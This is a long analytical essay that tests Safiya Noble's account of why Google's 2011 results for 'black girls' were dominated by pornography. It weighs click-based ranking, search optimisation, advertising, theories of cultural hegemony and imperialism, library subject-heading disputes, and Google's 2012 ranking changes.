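Noble accepts that clicks affect ranking. In her book, she quotes Max Holloway of the trade publication Search Engine Watch, who wrote that clicking or not clicking on a result changes later results. Testimony in United States v. Google, an antitrust case that a federal court decided in August 2024, supports him. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, described a ranking system called Navboost, which uses about thirteen months of records of what people clicked after each query. He agreed that Navboost dated back to around 2005, so Google was probably using clicks this way when Noble saved her page of results.

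Nobody outside Google knows what people clicked after typing "black girls" that year. Noble cites an estimate of 68 million daily searches for pornography, but most of those searches presumably used other terms.

Clicks could fill the top of the page with pornography even if most searchers didn't want it. Suppose 1,000 people type the query and each clicks on one site. Of these, 400 want pornography and split evenly over five sites, giving each site 80 clicks. The other 600 want other things, such as a band, a blog about hair or material for homework, and they split evenly over twenty sites, giving each site 30 clicks.

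| What people want | People | Sites | Clicks per site | Places if clicks decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 400 | 5 | 80 | 1 to 5 |
| Other things | 600 | 20 | 30 | 6 to 10, for five of the twenty sites |

Pornographic sites take the top five places, which is half of the first page and happens to be the share Noble counted. Fewer than 400 people would be enough to produce this result. If 200 of the 1,000 searchers wanted pornography, its five sites would get 40 clicks each, and so would the twenty sites chosen by the other 800 people. Pornography therefore takes all five top places whenever more than 20% of searchers want it.

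The second round of counting would make matters worse. Fifteen of the twenty other sites are no longer on the first page, and few people look further, so those sites get almost no clicks however good they are. A system that learned from clicks alone would keep them off the first page. Google uses many other signals, so its real results need not get stuck like this, but what people click still depends partly on what the page shows them.

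### Could Black girls have outvoted everyone else?

In her 2013 article, Noble argues that even if every Black girl went online to look for herself, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them, so other people's searches would determine what a search for "Black girls" returns. In her book, she asks how any minority can influence the way it appears in search results if the majority rules.

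In the example, a small group can move a site to the top of the results if its members all choose it. Suppose 53 of the 600 people who don't want pornography choose the same site, while the other 547 spread their clicks as before. That site gets just over 80 clicks and ranks first. The people looking for pornography were also a minority, at 400 in 1,000, but the sites they chose ranked high because they wanted much the same thing. Girls with different interests have no reason to all choose the same site.

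Even if a minority of users got a page they liked to the top, the five pornographic sites would only drop to places two to six. Users can raise a page by clicking on it, but they can't lower one that way, and a click made in shock counts the same as a customer's. Noble's point therefore holds in a narrower form: a minority can sometimes get a page it likes to the top, but it can't remove the pages that other people like.

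Noble also makes a weaker argument in the book, that popularity can't explain the results because nobody had to type "porn" to get them. If enough people typed only "black girls" and then clicked on pornography, a system that learns from clicks would still connect the two. Noble had put the point better in 2013, when she wrote that it "does not matter" whether such searches are popular. She accepted that Google might have used popularity as a shortcut, but objected to the shortcut itself. Click data couldn't refute that objection, because it is about what Google ought to do.

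Noble disputes the view that search results only reflect the people who search, and she criticised a 2013 United Nations campaign for encouraging it. For the campaign, the advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai placed genuine Google suggestions over the mouths of women of colour. After "women cannot", for example, the suggestions included "drive" and "be trusted". Christopher Hunt, the art director, said that the negative searches had shocked his team. Noble calls the campaign an important critique of sexist attitudes, but she objects that it blames only users and leaves out the software that selects what they see.

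The argument that search mirrors society is strongest for autocomplete, which draws on real searches. But people who type "women should not" are not representative of the public. Someone who has no objection to women voting has little reason to begin a search that way, and some who do may be looking for evidence of sexism. The suggestions could accurately reflect these searches and still be a poor guide to what most people believe.

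Google also has to choose how to rank results. In the example, 40% of searchers wanted pornography, and it took the top five places. If Google instead divided the ten places in proportion to what searchers wanted, pornography would get four, and Google would still have to decide which four. Both pages reflect the same searchers, so calling the results a mirror of what people want doesn't settle which page Google should show.

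### What the web contained

In July 2020 the news organisation The Markup found that Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms to advertisers, still linked "Black girls" mainly with pornography. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told the reporters that Google was reflecting what was on the internet, which she saw as a large part of the problem. She said pornography companies had probably been better than people writing for young Black women at making pages that Google could connect with those words. There was "just not enough editorial content" for Google to find and show. She wanted Google to change the tool, and Black-owned businesses to publish more and choose their keywords better.

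Google spokesperson Suzanne Blackburn agreed with part of this. She said Google's products constantly take in data from the web, so biases and stereotypes in the wider culture can become fixed in its algorithms. Noble told The Markup that there had been "all kinds of different online Black communities", but that search engines had not seemed to match how those communities represented themselves.

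Pornography made up less than 4% of the web, going by rough figures in Noble's work. Her 2013 article cites an estimate of 420 million pages of pornography in 2006, and her book puts the number of documents that Google could have indexed at eleven and a half billion or more. But the relevant share is that of pages containing the words "black girls", which was surely much higher. Noble draws on the work of Mireille Miller-Young, who studies how the pornography industry turned the fetishisation of Black women into new markets. A site that sells by race has to put the racial label on its pages, probably many times. A Black teenager who writes about her school or her favourite singer has little reason to keep calling herself a "black girl".

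Shambo and Noble could therefore both be partly right. The communities existed, but many of their pages may have lacked the words that a search engine looks for first.

A shortage of content still doesn't explain the whole page well, because Google had only ten places to fill. Three already went to blogs about the lives of Black women and girls, so a few more suitable pages would have been enough. Pornography stopped dominating the results in 2012, a few months after Noble's article in *Bitch*, and the web can't have changed much in that time. Suitable pages had probably existed in 2011 but ranked too low. Shambo was also talking about a different product nine years later, and her argument better explains why pornography was easy to find than why so little else appeared.

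Search engines have also returned strange results when there were plenty of serious pages to choose from. In their 1998 paper, Brin and Page reported that one of the most popular engines put a joke of the day first in a search for "Bill Clinton", who was then president of the United States.

### Optimisation by the pornography industry

Pornography companies had both the incentive and the means to compete for the top search results. Noble cites a valuation of $96 billion for the industry in 2006 and links the industry with technical innovation in video streaming, online payment and search. Such companies would have known how to raise a site's ranking.

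The saved page contains some hints that pornographic sites had been optimised for this search. The top listing repeated one crude noun four times, which resembles the keyword repetition that Google's rules forbid, but pornographic sites use crude words whether or not anyone has optimised them. The site in first place had also changed since 2010, as one would expect if businesses were competing for the position, but one site can replace another for many reasons. The links to the top site would have been better evidence. If most of them came from a network of sites with the same owner, somebody had probably built them to raise its rank. Noble doesn't report checking this.

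Noble discusses search engine optimisation together with Google bombing, the mass linking that once tied George W. Bush to "miserable failure". According to internet lore, the term comes from Adam Mathes, who linked the words "talentless hack" to a friend's website in 2001. Later campaigns associated insults with the names of Rick Santorum, then a US senator, and the singer Justin Bieber. Noble cites research by the information scientist Judit Bar-Ilan, which found that the effects can last when people organise the campaign well.

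Google bombing is an unlikely cause of the results for "black girls". People use it to attach a phrase to an unrelated page, usually as a joke or a protest. The pornographic sites advertised Black women in their own text, so they already matched the query. Google bombing does show that outsiders could take over the results for a person's name, even a famous person's.

Ordinary optimisation probably helped determine which pornographic sites ranked highest. It may not explain why pornography as a whole ranked so highly, since Google wrote the ranking rules and could change them when site owners exploited them.

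### Did advertising shape the organic results?

Noble's strongest causal claim is that paid advertising helps drive content to the top of Google's rankings, and that the advertising algorithm influences even results that don't look like advertisements. "Google creates advertising algorithms, not information algorithms," she writes. If she is right, the money Google took from pornography advertisers could help explain the unpaid listings beside their ads.

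She finds support in an appendix to Google's founding paper, titled "Advertising and Mixed Motives". In it, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their example was a search for "cellular phone" on their own prototype, which returned a study of how phone calls distract drivers among its top results. A search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

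Brin and Page described three ways in which the bias could work:

- A search engine could sell the top places outright. One called OpenText had reportedly done so, and the public outcry helped to finish it as a search engine.
- It could quietly add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from their competitors' scores, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.
- It could profit from leaving its results poor. Brin and Page had noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when someone typed the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that name, which it wouldn't have needed on a better search engine.

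Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and belonged to academia. They then built Google into an advertising company, so Noble's emphasis on the appendix to their paper is understandable. But they were describing incentives and other companies' conduct, so their warning is not evidence of what Google did in 2011.

The airline example also doesn't fit the "black girls" page well. A search engine that wanted more money from pornography advertisers would have reason to rank free pornographic listings low, so that people had to click on the paid ones. Google instead listed pornography first in the organic results for free, next to advertisements for much the same product. Google might still have gained if people who found pornography easily came back to search again, but it would benefit in the same way from any site that satisfied searchers,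 whether or not the site's owner advertised.

Noble's direct evidence that advertisers influence organic rank is thin. She mistakenly says that PageRank places advertisements, though elsewhere in the same chapter she correctly says that it is for web results and not for paid advertising. She also cites a 2010 report by Inside Google, a project of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, and says it shows that Google moves sites that buy advertising to the top. But the examples she gives from it are of Google putting its own services first, such as YouTube above other video sites and Google Maps above MapQuest. This would also be commercial bias, but it would not help a pornography company that Google didn't own.

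Google denies that advertising has any effect on organic results. It repeated the denial in October 2023, after *Wired* published an opinion piece by Megan Gray, a former lawyer for the US Federal Trade Commission and for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. According to Pixel Envy's *Available Evidence Does Not Support the Claim That Google Silently Alters Search*, Gray alleged that Google secretly replaces queries with more profitable ones, so that a search for "children's clothing" becomes a search for a particular brand. *Wired* withdrew the piece. Gray maintained that Google's search and advertising teams worked together to turn non-commercial queries into commercial ones, which Google also denied. Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain* considers it plausible that money could improperly influence ranking but concludes that Gray's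 documents did not show it.

Search Engine Roundtable reproduced a better objection to Google's statement, from a marketing agency. The number and position of advertisements affect what people see and how many of them click on the organic results, even when the order of those results stays the same. If four advertisements fill the top of a screen, the first organic result gets fewer clicks.

The 2024 court findings support a weak commercial influence more than a strong one. The court described organic links as unpaid and found that about 80% of Google's queries are non-commercial, meaning that Google doesn't try to make money from them with advertisements, so most searches have no advertiser on the page to favour. Noble's page did carry advertisements, so it would be among the other 20% if the same pattern held in 2011.

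The court also found that about 80% of general searches already went through Google by 2009. In 2020 Google studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. A company in that position has little financial reason to hurry to fix results that insult a group of people. This could help explain why explicit pages kept appearing for "black girls" from 2009 to 2012, although Google's study came much later and the court was not considering Noble's case.

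Google's Keyword Planner, a tool for advertisers, still connected "Black girls" with pornography in 2020, about eight years after the organic results had improved. This is evidence against a close tie between Google's advertising system and its organic ranking, because the two should have changed together if the ranking had followed advertising.

On this evidence, pornography companies probably did not buy their places in the organic results, either directly or by advertising. Google's dependence on advertising may have made it slow to correct bad results, and Google profited when people clicked on the sexual advertisements beside them. Noble's line about "advertising algorithms" fairly describes how Google makes its money, but she hasn't shown that it describes how Google ranked these pages.

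### A query with several meanings

A search engine can infer from clicks and matching words that some people who type "black girls" want pornography. Google still has to decide how much of the first page to give those people. Ranking by clicks isn't always the best choice, even if the only aim is to satisfy as many people as possible.

In another version of the example with 1,000 searchers, each of the 600 wants one particular site. The 400 who want pornography might be happy with any of the five sites, or each might want a particular one. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would find something they wanted on each of three different first pages.

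| First page | Any pornographic site will do | Each wants a particular one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pornographic, 5 other | 550 | 550 |
| 1 pornographic, 9 other | 670 | 350 |
| 0 pornographic, 10 other | 300 | 300 |

If any pornographic site will do, one listing serves all 400 people, and the other four places can go to pages that serve another 120. The first column is probably closer to real life, because someone who wants a particular site can type its name. The court found that nearly 12% of Google's queries are searches of this kind. A page that was half pornography may therefore have served searchers badly as a group, even apart from the harm to Black girls.

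Choosing results by counting satisfied people would still leave one explicit listing on the page, and it treats every disappointment as equally bad. An adult looking for pornography could add a word and search again, but a child looking for a blog would already have seen the pornography. Noble's objection to the "shortcut" makes most sense as a claim that Google should not assume a sexual meaning when a query contains no sexual word, even if many people have one in mind.

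Google keeps its ranking rules secret, so outsiders can't say how it weighed these risks in 2011, but its response to complaints about the query "Jew" gives some idea. It advised people to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead, and said it could do nothing about white supremacists' use of the shorter word. Noble objects that this makes searchers responsible for results Google controls. Such advice would have helped Black girls even less, because they have no more neutral name for themselves to type.

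But Google could intervene when it chose to. In 2002, Harvard researchers Benjamin Edelman and Jonathan Zittrain concluded that it was leaving neo-Nazi sites out of its results where local law prohibited them. In November 2009, an image search for Michelle Obama returned a doctored picture of her as a monkey. Google posted a disclaimer and then adjusted its algorithm to push the picture down, according to Noble, who cites the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan. Google could have moved explicit pages down for "black girls" in the same way, whatever people clicked and however well pornographers optimised their sites. Noble believes it did so in 2012, though The Markup noted that Google made no official statement about the change.

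## What does it mean to say that Google imposes a culture?

Noble's main complaint survives even if her account of the causes is partly wrong. Whatever put pornography at the top, Google offered it to the public as the best answer to a two-word query about a group of people. Noble built a general argument about power on this, mostly in her 2013 article and the book's first chapter. She doesn't set it out in steps, but it comes to this:

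1. People take the top results of a search as credible.
2. What reaches the top depends on what majorities want and what companies pay for.
3. The people whom the results describe have little power to change them.
4. So a private company spreads a dominant group's picture of other people, and the public takes it as fact.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the three premises. Someone who searches for "flat earth" and gets pages by believers can trust Google completely to find relevant pages and still think the planet is round. Noble's argument also requires that people read the results for a group's name as information about that group. This is most likely when the searcher knows few members of the group, which is the case that worries her. In her interview with Social Science Space, she described people who have little contact with others unlike themselves and use a search engine to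 "learn something here about this group of people".

### Hegemony and two terms of Noble's own

Noble takes the idea of cultural hegemony from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. A group has cultural hegemony when its view of the world seems natural to everyone, including the people it harms, so the group seldom needs force to stay dominant. She thinks Google's reputation for objectivity has this effect. If people believe that a neutral formula finds whatever is most popular, they see racist results as a fact about the world that nobody could have prevented.

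Noble writes that users consent to Google's results by continuing to use it, but adds that they can hardly avoid it, because schools, universities and libraries have built Google's products into education. A pupil whose school relies on Google has consented only in a weak sense. Gramsci's idea still applies, since he was describing habits of thought more than decisions, but continued use is poor evidence that people approve of what they see.

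Noble uses the term "algorithmic oppression" for discrimination built into automated systems, including insulting search results and decisions about individuals. One of her examples is software that American judges used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals far more often than white ones.

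"Technological redlining" is closer to that second kind of case. Redlining originally meant refusing loans or insurance to people in Black neighbourhoods, which lenders' maps outlined in red. In the book's introduction, Noble describes people of colour paying higher interest rates or premiums because of their race, and uses "technological redlining" for digital decisions that profile people in a similar way. The sentencing software fits this definition well, but the "black girls" page fits it badly because Google did not refuse anybody a service or charge them more. At most, Black girls who looked themselves up got worse service from the same free product than other people did.

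### Do people believe what a search engine shows them?

For evidence of trust, Noble relies on the Pew surveys. In 2012, by her account, 73% of search engine users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. Some 66% considered search engines a fair and unbiased source, slightly more than in 2005. Most users did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results, and only 8% said they could always tell which was which. (Noble lists these last two findings with those from 2012, but they probably come from the 2005 survey.)

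Pew asked about information in general, and much of what people look up is uncontroversial. A person could think most of what they find is accurate and still distrust a page of pornographic results about Black girls. In the same surveys, 45% of users said in 2005 that they would stop using search engines they thought were unclear about paid results, and 73% objected in 2012 to a search engine tracking their searches to personalise later results. People seem to have trusted the results more than the business behind them. This partly supports Noble's argument that people would be less trusting if they could see the commercial side.

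The figures are also old. In January 2024 Noble told Social Science Space that, in the last Pew study she had looked at, more than 70% of people considered search engines trustworthy. That sounds like the 2012 figure again. It doesn't measure how much people trust Google in 2026, when an AI summary often appears above the links.

Some people do read results critically. When a class search returned pornography, Noble's students took it as a sign that something had gone wrong, not as information about Black girls. But they still trusted Google enough to suspect themselves and the computer first.

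Noble answers the objection by arguing that people come to trust Google through ordinary use. In a Colorlines interview, *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, Adams (2021) asked her what people get wrong when they treat Google as an arbiter of truth. She said that they look up simple things, such as when a shopping centre closes, and get the right answer, then bring the same confidence to disputed social questions. On social media, she said, users know that what they see depends on whom they follow. She also said that one reason people still imagine somebody knowledgeable has checked Google's results is that experts compiled the web's early directories by hand.

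This is a plausible account of how trust in search results about pizza could extend to results about race, but Noble doesn't test it. If it is right, people who use search mostly for practical facts should, for example, be more easily misled about unfamiliar groups. Unlike people who have never met any Black girls, Black girls can compare a results page with their own lives. Surveys of general trust don't separate these readers. The experiments in a later section come closer to measuring how results affect beliefs.

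### Whose values reach the top?

"Majority" is probably the wrong word for the people whose wishes shaped the 2011 page. In the earlier example with 1,000 searchers, a minority took the top places because its clicks were concentrated on a few similar sites. Companies with money and skill could gain further from search engine optimisation, although the evidence that advertisers also influenced the organic results is weak. It would be more accurate to start from the premise that the top places go to sites favoured by large groups that want similar things, and to sites whose owners are good at promoting them.

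It is less obvious that these groups speak for a dominant culture. Many Americans in 2011 disapproved of pornography, including plenty of white and conservative ones, and the companies that made it were not widely respected. Noble could answer that the industry sold a picture of Black women that respectable people had also printed and filmed for generations. That would support the claim that the stereotype was widespread, but it doesn't show that most people in the dominant group would have chosen this page of results.

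A different objection is that no ranking is neutral. An engine run by librarians or feminists would also favour some pages, so calling Google biased would not distinguish it from any other engine. Noble agrees that neutrality is impossible, but she objects to Google's claim to it. She points to an infographic from early 2013 in which Google said it sorted more than 30 trillion pages using over 200 factors, and credited its own employees with the ideas behind search. In Noble's reading, this undercuts Google's habit of attributing offensive results to an algorithm. If engineers choose the factors, the company is responsible for the results.

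That reply deals with Google's honesty, but a company could admit that its ranking was a matter of judgement and still put pornography first. Noble needs a standard for calling one ranking worse than another, and hers is social justice for people whom society systematically oppresses. The 2011 page also fails the less political standard of satisfying searchers, because half a page of pornography probably served them badly as a group. The two standards would conflict if nearly everyone who typed a group's name wanted material that its members found degrading. An engine that aimed only to satisfy searchers would then show that material, and Noble would object.

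### How a group can be both visible and invisible

Noble claims that "hyper-visibility" makes Black women and girls invisible. Others can see and use an image of them without seeing them as people who want things, know things and disagree with one another.

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson on careers searches for "black girls" to find out what interests some of her pupils. If Google returned nothing, she would know to look elsewhere, but a full page of results gives her no such warning. Half of it presents Black girls as sexual objects, and she may close it knowing no more about what they study or want to become. Women in sport had a similar problem. Noble told Social Science Space that in 2012 a search for women athletes led first to lists of the "sexiest" ones, which made the athletes visible but included little about how they played.

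Noble also describes the sexual stereotype as a "silencing mechanism" that makes it harder for Black women to gain social, political and economic influence. A group that the public knows mainly through a caricature has to dispute it before people will listen to the group's views on schools or wages. Noble argues that people tend to judge members of marginalised groups by the group's reputation, but are more likely to treat powerful people as individuals. An insulting page about bankers would therefore do an individual banker little damage.

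Noble overstates the case when she writes that the sexual images on the page render other ways of representing Black girls "non-existent". By her own count, three of the ten results were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls. Elsewhere in the article she says the page left their lives "largely invisible", which fits the evidence better.

### Is this cultural imperialism?

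Noble writes of "cultural hegemony" and "social hegemony". She does not use the phrase "cultural imperialism" in the main text of the 2013 article or in the book's first chapter, so applying it to her argument is an interpretation. The phrase also has at least two meanings.

Herbert Schiller, an American media scholar, applied the idea of imposing a culture to power between countries. In *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976), he argued that institutions in weaker countries come to adopt the values of powerful countries at the centre of the world economy, partly through imported media and advertising. Noble cites Schiller for a different argument, that selling information that used to be public harms democracy.

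In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young listed cultural imperialism as one of five forms of oppression. She used the phrase for relations between groups, often within one country. A dominant group treats its own experience as the normal human experience and everybody else as a deviation from it. The others are marked by stereotypes, while their own view of the world goes unnoticed. This is very close to Noble's idea of being hyper-visible and invisible at once.

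| | Schiller's sense | Young's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Who dominates | Companies and institutions of a powerful country | A group whose outlook passes for normal |
| Who is dominated | People in weaker countries | Groups that others define by stereotypes |
| Evidence to look for | Foreign pages crowding out local ones | Plain words returning the dominant group, and group names returning stereotypes |
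| The "black girls" page of 2011 | Poor fit | Good fit, with part of the evidence missing |

Schiller's meaning fits the 2011 page poorly because no culture crossed a border. An American in Illinois used an American search engine and got a stereotype with a long American history. Schiller's meaning would fit better if someone in Nairobi searched for a local subject and got mostly American pages.

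*Thinking of Google Search as #DigitalColonialism*, a commentary from The Good Men Project, is closer to Schiller's argument. It objects that a search for "Ubuntu", a southern African idea that means roughly that people become fully human through one another, leads to a technology business of that name and not to African scholars who explain the idea. Even this case is mixed, because Mark Shuttleworth, who started the Ubuntu operating system, grew up in South Africa.

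Young's definition fits the "black girls" page in one important respect, because the results treated a sexual meaning as the ordinary one even though the words don't mention sex. The image searches fit her definition more fully. "Doctor" and "professor style" returned mostly white people, although neither phrase mentions race. Noble told Social Science Space that a search for "Black athletes" will bring up mostly men, because people treat the noun as male unless somebody adds "women". A count for "girls" or "white girls" on the same day in 2011 would show whether the dominant group escaped the same treatment, but that count is missing.

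### Imposing a culture without meaning to

There is no evidence that anybody at Google wanted this outcome, although the word "imposes" suggests that somebody did. Noble told Social Science Space that she was "not really interested" in programmers' intentions, and that outcomes are a better place to start when solving a problem. In her book she quotes George Lipsitz, who argues that people who count only deliberate acts by individuals as racism will miss the collective behaviour that steers opportunities from one group to another.

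Automated systems can reproduce a prejudice that none of their makers intended. The technology site Digital Trends gives the example of Google's app store, which recommended an app for locating sex offenders to people who had downloaded Grindr, a social app for gay men. The software could have picked up an association that was already common, even if no programmer believed that gay men are predators.

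Noble does sometimes consider motives, however. In the book's introduction, she says that search results like these reflect either "willful neglect" or a drive for profit. She also cites a 2017 memo in which, by her account, the Google engineer James Damore argued that women are psychologically less suited to software engineering. She uses it to question whether people with such views can build neutral tools. One employee's memo is weak evidence about how Google ranked pages six years earlier, and she doesn't need it if she is judging Google by outcomes.

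Her point about who worked at Google is more useful. She told Social Science Space that if Black and Latino people make up 3% of a company's workforce, nobody should expect it to ask the right questions or run the right tests. Noble herself searched for "black girls" in 2009 because a friend suggested it. A team with more people who had reason to type those words might have found the problem sooner, whatever anyone intended. Once people have complained about a result, a company that leaves it in place can no longer say it didn't know. Google was in that position by 2005 with its results for "Jew".

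### What libraries got wrong, and how people changed it

Noble compares Google with libraries, which also have a history of describing people in insulting ways. Her dissertation traces web indexing back to library classification, and the book cites research on how catalogues misrepresented women, Black people, Asian Americans, Jewish people and the Roma. Many of the insulting descriptions were in the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a list of standard terms that American libraries use to describe what a book is about. Readers had to use the Library's term for a subject to look it up.

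Critics could at least see the terms they were fighting. Sanford Berman, a librarian, began a long campaign against biased headings around 1970. The American Historical Association reports that the Library deleted "Yellow peril" and "Jewish question" in the 1980s and has since changed "Gypsies" to "Romanies". In 2006 it changed "God" to "God (Christianity)", so the unqualified word no longer meant the Christian God. This undid one instance of what Young described, a dominant group's outlook passing for the norm. The association adds that any one change is hard to trace directly to activists.

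The dispute over the heading "Illegal aliens" shows how slow the process can be. Students at Dartmouth College objected to the heading, and in March 2016 the Library of Congress said it would replace it because the phrase had "taken on a pejorative tone" (quoted in Tignor, 2017, *Library of Congress Letter Announcing Illegal Alien Change*). In May, Republicans sent a letter accusing the Library of having "bowed to the political pressure of the moment" (quoted in Tignor, 2017, *Republicans Letter to The Library of Congress about Illegal Alien Subject Heading*). The Library opened a page for public comments the same month. It was still using the terms three years later, according to *“Aliens” vs. Catalogers*. The American Library Association welcomed the heading's removal in November 2021 (infoDOCKET, 2021, *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings*). By then the libraries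 at Berkeley and Harvard had stopped using the phrase.

Google changed much faster than the Library. Pornography stopped dominating the "black girls" results within months of Noble's article in *Bitch*, though the article may not have been the cause. But the Library's critics knew what it had decided, why, and who objected. Google gave no reasons for its change, and even the date is uncertain.

Openness also has a drawback that bears on Noble's worry about majorities. When a list of headings is public, a minority can argue its case, but a majority can oppose it with more votes. In the letter of May 2016, elected politicians tried to keep a term that many of the people it described found insulting.

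The comparison also has limits, because a subject heading is a name somebody chose for a group, while Google's ranking for "black girls" ordered other people's pages. The Library could replace one phrase with another, but Google would have had to keep deciding which pages to move as the web changed.

Noble's claim that the people described have little power needs qualifying, because organised groups did get responses from Google. Sergey Brin wrote a personal letter to the Anti-Defamation League about the results for "Jew", and in June 2012 Google settled a claim by a French antiracism organisation over suggestions that linked people's names with the same word. French law helped that group by restricting the storage of data on ethnic identity. American civil rights organisations have long monitored how television and newspapers portray Black people, but no comparable body was watching search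 results for Black girls in 2011. Noble notes that American law also leaves groups little recourse, since it protects even hateful speech and makes harm hard to prove.

### Who owns the words "black girls"?

In the 2013 article, Noble suggests that groups could claim the terms for their racial identity as property. She bases this on the essay "Whiteness as Property", in which the legal scholar Cheryl Harris argued that American law had long treated being white as something a person owned, with benefits that courts would protect and a right to keep others out. In 1896, for example, lawyers for Homer Plessy, who was challenging segregated trains, told the Supreme Court that a reputation for being white was property. Noble reasons that if whiteness could be property, the names of groups that have suffered from it might be too.

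But Harris described whiteness as property in order to condemn it. The right to exclude made it unjust, and a group that owned its name would need the same right to keep pornographers from using it. Noble would also need the group's permission to use the name in her article. The group would have to settle who belongs and who speaks for the rest. Noble writes that groups adopt racial labels but also have them imposed from outside. Some Black women work in pornography and describe themselves as Black in their own advertising. Black Girls Code and Black Girls Rock! both use "Black girls" in their names, and neither could reasonably stop the other from doing so.

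Owning the words might not have changed the search results. Advertisers buy a place beside the results, not the words themselves, and nobody buys the organic listings. A trademark, the nearest thing in existing law to owning a word, mostly stops businesses from using a name in ways that mislead customers, and it doesn't take ordinary words out of use.

Noble's idea makes more sense as a demand for a say in how others use a group's name. Librarians have gained that say without owning any words. Library Journal's *Why LC Should Drop Illegal Aliens* describes how the Chicano Database grew out of a dispute at Berkeley over the Library of Congress headings and came to have its own terms for Mexican American subjects. Librarians in Asian American studies changed headings such as "Yellow Peril", along with a class number that filed Japanese Americans held in wartime camps under "enemy aliens". Librarians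 could make these changes because they ran their own catalogues, but Black girls had no control over the index most people searched.

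## What has Google changed, and did the changes reach the cause?

Google has changed its results for the names of groups several times, usually after public complaints. In one of the earliest disputes, over the word "Jew", it first refused to change anything.

### The notice about "Jew"

In March 2004 an antisemitic site ranked first among more than 1.72 million Google results for "Jew", according to Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004). The fact-checking site Snopes found that it had usually ranked first since 2001, though few people had noticed. Google spokesman David Krane called the result offensive but said that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes". Google made exceptions only for illegal content.

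Steven Weinstock, a New York property investor, started a petition asking Google to remove the site. He had more than 118,000 replies by late April by his own count, according to *Google flap shows Web challenge*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. Krane answered that petitions had no effect on ranking.

Daniel Sieradski, who edited a blog called Jewschool, instead asked other sites to link the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's article on the subject. Within weeks that article ranked first. The antisemitic site had also lost its web host for nearly a week, which several people thought had lowered its rank. Neo-Nazi sites then began their own linking campaign. A year later the antisemitic site was back at the top, according to haGalil's *Holocaust-Leugnung im Internet* (2005), which cited an Israeli newspaper.

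Google's own response was a notice headed "Offensive Search Results". Noble dates it to 2011, but JTA described it in April 2004, so it was about eight years old when she found a link to it in 2012. The linguist Nunberg (2012) reproduced a version in *"Jew" in Wikipedia*, a message to a mailing list. In that version, Google recommends searching for "Judaism", "Jewish" or "Jewish people" instead, and explains that antisemites often use the word "Jew", while Jewish organisations tend to write "Jewish". Nunberg added that Google looked at how prominent a word was on a page, for example in headings, where the singular "Jew" is fairly uncommon.

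This helps explain how the site reached the top, but not why Google left it there. In *The Google Dilemma*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2009) argues that Google could not simply blame its computers, because its programmers had chosen the criteria and could have chosen others. He contrasts the case with that of Search King, an Oklahoma web company whose score fell from 8 to 4 on Google's ten-point scale in 2002. Some observers said the company had been getting its clients to link to one another to raise their rankings. When Search King sued, Google admitted nothing, in Grimmelmann's paraphrase, but instead of blaming its computers, it said it would have had good reason to punish the company. The court ruled that the US Constitution protected Google's rankings as speech.

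So Google was legally free to lower a page, and defended doing so when it suspected cheating. It left the antisemitic site alone as a matter of policy. That policy has some merit, because a company that moves pages whenever enough people complain will also hear from people who want to bury accurate reports about themselves. The Independent quoted a similarly worded Google statement about a racist image result, which said that the company doesn't remove pages simply because people complain.

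### What changed for "black girls" in 2012

Noble's accounts differ on whether she saw pornography stop dominating the "black girls" results in April or August 2012. Google never announced a change to this query, but it published long lists of its changes to search that year. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) covers February, later posts in the series run to July, and Google's *Inside Search* (2012) covers August and September. None of them mentions "black girls", but several of the listed changes could have affected the results.

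| Month in 2012 | What Google changed | Could it explain the improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Made irrelevant adult content less likely "for many queries" | Yes, especially if the results improved by April |
| April | Got better at detecting pages stuffed with keywords | Perhaps, since the top listing in 2011 repeated one noun four times |
| June | Made synonym matching less likely to return unwanted adult content | Yes, if the results improved in August |
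| July | Got better at detecting adult content for SafeSearch | Perhaps, if this also affected ordinary web results |
| August | Refreshed the data for Panda, a system that favours high-quality sites | Perhaps |
| December | Stopped showing explicit images unless people searched for them | No, because it came too late and concerned images |

The February change is closest to what Noble described. The June change, in Google's list for June and July, fits less well than it first appears to, because synonyms help a page match a query whose words it doesn't contain, and the pornographic sites of 2011 probably matched without that help. Google's list for May mentions expanding to other countries an algorithm for results on the border between adult and general content, so Google already had a tool for cases much like this one. Most of the SafeSearch changes listed for August applied to images,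 videos or the strict setting, so they would not have changed the default web results Noble had saved.

Noble's book links the August improvement to the release of Panda. But Google was already refreshing Panda's data in February, so the release can't have caused the August change. The August refresh might have, if the new data led Google to rate the pornographic sites lower.

The lists also can't rule out an unannounced change. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that the list for August and September left out two ranking changes Google was known to have made in September. A match in timing doesn't prove much either. Google reported 86 changes for June and July and 65 for August and September, more than one a day, so an improvement on any date would have come soon after some change.

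The Markup credits Noble's article in *Bitch* with the change, but no evidence from inside Google has confirmed this. In *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'*, the Reuters reporter Dave instead credits Noble's 2013 journal article, which can't have caused the change because it already reports it.

Noble also wrote in 2013 that results for Latina and Asian women and girls were still heavily sexualised. Google may have fixed only the query that drew bad publicity, or it may have made a general change that had uneven effects. Suppose explicit pages score 80 points for both "black girls" and "Latina girls", while the ten best other pages score about 70 for the first query and about 50 for the second. If Google takes 20 points from every explicit page, they fall to 60, so they disappear from the first page for "black girls" but stay at the top for "Latina girls".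 Saved results for both queries from the days around the change would help to show whether this happened, but nobody seems to have published any.

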